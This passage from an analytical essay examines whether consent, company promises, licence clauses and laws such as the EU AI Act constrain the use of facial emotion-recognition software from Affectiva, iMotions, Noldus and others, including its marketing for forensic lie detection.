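Some critics doubt that consent can justify emotion reading even when a company asks for it properly. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) imagines systems that, unlike present ones, are perfectly accurate. In one scenario, a surgeon going through a divorce and a custody dispute arrives at work, glad to concentrate on her patients. A hospital monitor announces that she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed", and her colleagues look up. She had formally agreed to be monitored as a surgeon, but the system could not do this without also detecting her feelings as a mother going through a divorce.

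Prégent argues that consent works for a particular disclosure on a particular occasion. The surgeon has lost the broader ability to decide how much of her feelings other people can see. We rely on that ability to be polite to a tiresome colleague or calm in front of a frightened patient, so other people also lose something when she loses it, and her consent cannot settle the matter for them.

The argument is persuasive about workplaces and dinner tables, but it does not rule out a short webcam session with a clear beginning and end. Prégent allows that consent might be enough at an airport checkpoint, where the encounter is brief and does not depend on an exchange of feelings. But she acknowledges that people who need to travel are under pressure to agree, which supports el Kaliouby's refusal to work with airports at all.

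A simpler objection is that consent does not make an inference accurate. If a panel member smiles from embarrassment and the program scores it as joy, her agreement to be recorded does not correct the score. As Prégent notes, engineers have no direct record of what anyone felt, so they cannot easily train the program to avoid such mistakes. A person can check whether a picture contains a dog, but the label "happy" is usually someone's opinion of a face or the subject's own report.

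Bad inferences also weaken consent. Someone who agrees to let a camera "read her emotions" has misunderstood what she is consenting to if the camera mostly measures how her mouth moves.

Affectiva's *Face Value*, an undated post that cites research from 2021, is the company's fullest reply to its critics. It argues that we clearly learn something about other people from their facial expressions, and that the company's software has produced results that predicted sales and memory. It also says the software concentrates on more than 20 facial movements rather than the six classic emotions that critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett dispute. Analysts also know which advertisement people were watching, and can compare the reactions with survey answers and with norms from more than 90 countries. The company says it collects and processes all face videos with "explicit consent" and does not license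 its technology for surveillance or security. In a shorter statement, Affectiva called the criticisms "not relevant" to its technology as market researchers use it.

Much of this is fair for advertising research. An analyst who knows that a joke came at the twelfth second can make reasonable sense of two hundred smiles. But Affectiva goes too far in calling its accuracy "proven". *Facial Expression Analysis with AFFDEX and FACET*, a 2018 test of an earlier version, found acceptable accuracy on standardised pictures of posed expressions but worse results on more natural ones. The appeal to context also fails when no analyst knows what the person is reacting to. MarTech's reporter pointed out that shelfPoint could not tell whether a shopper was unhappy about the crisps or still upset about a row at home that morning.

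## Whether the promises bound customers and new owners

Cloverleaf's shelf read shoppers' faces without asking for their consent, but only Affectiva had promised to ask. Whether such a promise binds a customer depends on its form. It can be a founder's statement, a company policy, a clause in the customer's licence or a legal duty.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can check | What follows a breach |
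|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's statement | The founder, in conscience | Journalists and staff | Bad publicity |
| Company policy | The company, until it changes the policy | Staff, and sometimes a regulator | Complaints, and possibly a case for deception |
| Licence clause | The customer who accepts it | The supplier, if it finds out | Loss of the licence, or a claim for damages |
| Legal duty | Everyone the law covers | Regulators and courts | Orders and fines |

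Most of Affectiva's promises were public statements. In Roland Berger's *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*, for instance, el Kaliouby stressed that people in cars need to know that the system is observing them and must explicitly opt in. Her statement did not oblige carmakers to do anything. It mattered because she could turn down contracts as chief executive, but she had that power only while she held the job.

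The July 2022 privacy policy is firmer but narrower. In it, Affectiva promises never to collect data without informed consent in the webcam studies it runs itself. It only encourages customers to meet the same standard, and if a customer's contract has its own rules on personal information, the contract takes precedence. Affectiva also receives some recordings from developers and some information about how they use the SDK, so it can see some of what they do. But a recording of a face does not show whether the person agreed to be filmed. The policy does not mention the refusal of surveillance and lie detection.

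### A licence with the promises written in

Noldus, a Dutch company, sells FaceReader, a rival program for analysing facial expressions. Its *End-User License Agreement* (2026), revised on 17 November, bars customers from collecting biometric data from anyone without that person's prior informed consent. Customers may not build the software into a weapon, use it to collect biometric data in criminal or security investigations, or use it to watch people in public spaces for security purposes. The licence prohibits any other use that may violate fundamental human rights.

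The manual for Noldus' *FaceReader 10*, in a version updated in July 2026, has a slightly different list. It bars customers from collecting biometric data as evidence for a court, and adds that the software "cannot and shall not be used as a lie detector". The November licence drops that sentence but extends the ban from court evidence to investigations in general, so it covers a police interview better. A dating app that offered to score its users' honesty, with their consent, would plainly break the July wording. Under the November wording, Noldus would have to rely on something more general, such as the rule that the software is for research and training.

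Noldus' *End-User License Agreement* (2017) limited the software to research and excluded medical uses, but had no clause on consent, surveillance or lie detection. Noldus added these restrictions at some point in the next nine years and still sells the software, which suggests that a company can put such terms in writing and stay in business.

Enforcement is the weak part of the licence. Noldus may withdraw support and end the licence if it notices a forbidden use, but neither the section on use nor the one on termination gives it a right to inspect. The person on camera is not a party to the licence and would ordinarily be unable to enforce it. The terms do bind each side's successors, and a customer may pass the software on only once, to a buyer who accepts the same conditions. But they would not stop a future owner of Noldus from offering new customers a less restrictive licence.

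MorphCast, another supplier, similarly forbids customers in its terms to use the software for decisions about hiring, discipline, performance or dismissal, unless they have documented a specific medical or safety purpose and obtained explicit consent.

A supplier can also withdraw the function. *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project* (Dincer and Crawford, 2022) describes how Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to general customers in June 2022, partly because experts do not agree on what emotions are. Microsoft kept the function in an app for people with impaired vision. Withdrawing an online service stops even customers who would ignore a contract clause. Affectiva would find this harder because its SDK runs on the customer's own device.

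No text of Affectiva's SDK licence, past or present, is publicly available to compare with Noldus's, so PBS's report that the licensing agreement contained such terms remains second-hand. The wording would have mattered because the company could hardly have vetted every user. An unnamed respondent in *Affectiva Emotion SDK academic licensing*, an exchange on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, said the old SDK was free for personal projects and for companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue.

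### Broken promises and American consumer law

Even without a contract, a company that breaks a promise can face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, which polices unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC regards a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and matters to their decisions. A company's promises may still apply after it is sold. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC wrote to both companies that WhatsApp still had to honour its privacy promises to its users.

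Affectiva's promise about webcams fits this test well. If the company recorded a panel member without asking her, after publishing a policy that it never does so, it would have broken a specific promise that concerned her directly and may well have been why she took part. She could not sue under the FTC's statute herself, but the FTC could bring a case.

The refusal of surveillance work is a harder case. A panel member might have agreed to share her face partly because Affectiva said that it did not sell to security agencies, and she could reasonably feel misled if it quietly began to. But a company may generally change its policy on future customers if it does so openly. Shoppers in front of a shelf have an even weaker complaint, because most of them will never have heard of Affectiva, let alone relied on its promises. For them the FTC would have to argue unfairness by showing a substantial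 injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. It is not obvious that an anonymous joy score causes such an injury.

Dincer and Crawford urged the FTC to use both powers against companies that sell emotion recognition. They argue that these companies are deceptive because they mislead people about what a face can reveal. On that view, a company could keep every promise about consent and still deceive the people who consented.

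### From Affectiva to Smart Eye to iMotions

The sale to Smart Eye did not by itself cancel Affectiva's existing contracts, but it gave Smart Eye control over new ones. El Kaliouby stayed on as Smart Eye's deputy chief executive. Her biography in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers* dates the sale to June 2021 and describes ethics as a key priority in her new job. She still held the post in October 2023, according to AI Magazine's *Lifetime of Achievement* (2023). The Org's *Rana El Kaliouby* now lists her as an adviser to Smart Eye and a partner in the venture capital firm Blue Tulip Ventures, but does not date the change. An adviser can object to a contract but usually lacks the authority to refuse it.

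Smart Eye also bought iMotions, the Copenhagen company that already sold Affdex to researchers. The announcement is undated, but it appears directly after an item from May 2021 in iMotions' news list. iMotions was to keep running independently. It later absorbed Affectiva's advertising research business, and it now also sells the SDK.

iMotions' *Affectiva SDK*, the product's sales page in 2026, is aimed at advertisers, designers, carmakers, health companies and academics. They can try the software free for two weeks and then buy a licence "adapted to your use case". The software can pick out who is speaking in a video conference, and a version for Android phones came out in May 2026. The page sets no condition about consent and names no forbidden use. Sales pages seldom do, so the licence may be stricter, but a developer who wanted to watch employees on video calls would find nothing there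 to put him off.

iMotions does have written terms on consent. Under iMotions' *Data Processing Agreement* (2023), customers in the European Union must make sure that participants are properly informed and have consented. Any breach counts as a material breach of the main contract, which is usually a ground for ending it. This is the closest that the present sellers of Affdex come, in their published terms, to Affectiva's old promise.

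The agreement falls short in several ways. Customers outside the EU need only follow whatever privacy law applies to them. The agreement concerns personal data that iMotions handles on a customer's behalf, and a developer who runs the SDK entirely on people's phones may never send iMotions any. The audit clause lets customers inspect iMotions but doesn't let iMotions inspect customers. The consent clause mentions only participants, although the agreement refers to cameras picking up "unrelated third persons" who happen to be at the site.

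### The article on forensic science

iMotions' article *Forensic Science*, written for people interested in criminal investigation, is the hardest of the company's publications to reconcile with the founders' refusals. It is undated but probably appeared in the first half of 2026, because the company lists it a few places below a post on the Android release. It promotes iMotions Lab, a platform that records facial expressions, eye movements, sweating, heart rate and brain activity together, as a "more robust alternative" to the polygraph. iMotions says customers have used the platform in universities, healthcare and marketing, and increasingly in "forensic and security-related applications". The article also suggests analysing suspects' voices during interviews and says facial analysis can detect microexpressions.

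The article does not name Affectiva, and the face is only one of the signals it discusses. But iMotions elsewhere describes AFFDEX as the engine in its facial expression module, so a customer who followed the article's advice could well end up using AFFDEX.

iMotions acknowledges that this kind of lie detection remains mainly a matter for scientists and is not ready for the courtroom, and that laboratory results may not carry over to an interrogation. It notes that investigators relied on the polygraph more than the evidence supported and sometimes reached wrongful conclusions. It calls for rigorous validation, strict legal control and robust consent procedures. Some of the research it cites is more cautious than its sales pitch, including a paper by Burgoon called "Microexpressions are not the best way to catch a liar".

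Scientists have used Affdex to study deception. Slijkhuis, Watson and colleagues, in *The Face of Deception*, tested the idea that people copy a speaker's facial expressions less when the speaker is lying. They showed 65 people videos of police broadcasts about real child abductions, in which some speakers were lying, and asked them to judge who was truthful. Affdex, running inside iMotions, measured the viewers' faces. The viewers copied the liars slightly more than the honest speakers, the opposite of the prediction. The effect was small, and the researchers questioned whether mimicry is a valid sign of deception. They were repeating the experiment with clearer videos and less serious lies.

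Other uses on iMotions' website are closer to ordinary business. In one customer story, University of South Florida researchers used iMotions to look for facial signs that people were answering online surveys deceitfully. A market researcher who adopted the method would be checking individual respondents for dishonesty, which is lie detection even if the only penalty is exclusion from a survey.

iMotions has a good defense. It sells instruments to scientists and does not choose what they discover, and Slijkhuis and colleagues used Affdex to produce a result that should make the police less confident about reading faces. As El Kaliouby described it, she refused to sell the technology for lie detection, which is different from supplying it for an experiment with willing volunteers. Without such experiments, people would believe bad theories of lying for longer.

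But besides filling scientists' orders, iMotions wrote an article that offers its platform to practitioners as a better polygraph and presents security work as a growing use, although el Kaliouby had ruled out both for Affectiva. The article's caveats are only advice, which a buyer may ignore. The article therefore seems better read as marketing, although it is not evidence that iMotions has sold Affdex to anyone as a lie detector. iMotions could allow research and prohibit the other uses with a clause like Noldus's, which lets a university study lying with volunteers but bars a police force from using the same software on a suspect.

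### What European law requires

The European Union has made part of Affectiva's promise compulsory. Its AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers suppliers as well as employers and schools, since it also forbids putting a system on the market for these uses.

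For employees and students, this ban is stricter than what Affectiva promised, because an employer cannot avoid it by having staff sign a consent form. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), an American research group, wrote in comments to the Dutch data protection authority that students often lack the power to withdraw consent or change schools. EPIC wanted a ban in all settings. It also asked whether the company that made a system or the one that used it is at fault when the system violates someone's rights, because people often do not know that a system has assessed them.

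The Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a haulage company may still check whether its drivers are falling asleep. But iMotions recommends the SDK's new measure of yawning for detecting "fatigue, boredom, or drops in attention". An employer could probably use it legally to find tired drivers, but probably not to find bored clerks.

iMotions accepts that its facial analysis counts as emotion recognition under the Act. It argues that the ban does not reach research in which the participants merely happen to be students or employees, because nobody is assessing them in that role. It advises customers to avoid studies of students in lectures or exams. This is a reasonable reading, but it is a supplier's own reading, and iMotions drafted it before the European Commission issued guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025. iMotions adds that participants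 must be informed and give their consent wherever the research takes place.

Outside work and education, the Act mostly requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The *EU AI Act Notice* from DeepAffex, a supplier, explains to customers how to do this. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty began in August 2026. MorphCast mentions recently proposed changes to the timetable for the Act's separate duties on "high-risk" systems.

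If Cloverleaf installed its shelf in a Paris supermarket today, this duty would require the shop to tell customers about the sensor, but not to ask for their consent. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may go further, because anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of several. But the GDPR does not list data about emotions among the kinds it specially protects, so the shop might argue for a different basis or claim, as Cloverleaf did, that the data identified nobody. In Europe, opt-in consent for shoppers and car passengers therefore still depends partly on the seller's own standards. An American employer who monitors American staff falls outside the Act.

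The law leaves the most to the supplier's discretion in police work. While the EU was preparing to adopt the Act, an anonymous EU civil servant complained that it left emotion recognition open to police and migration officers, as Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports. The civil servant pointed to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project on an AI lie detector. The Act allows such systems but classes them as high-risk, so their makers and users must take precautions. It also waives the duty to inform people when the law permits the police to use a system to detect or investigate crimes.

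The Act lists polygraphs separately from emotion recognition. *Don’t be so emotional*, a legal article from 2024, criticises this as confusing, because a polygraph measures emotional responses to questions and so fits the Act's definition of emotion recognition. It also argues that by naming polygraphs, lawmakers gave some recognition to a pseudoscientific technology. A European police force may therefore be able to lawfully buy software that judges whether a suspect is lying, and a supplier that refuses the order does so by choice, as Affectiva did in 2011.
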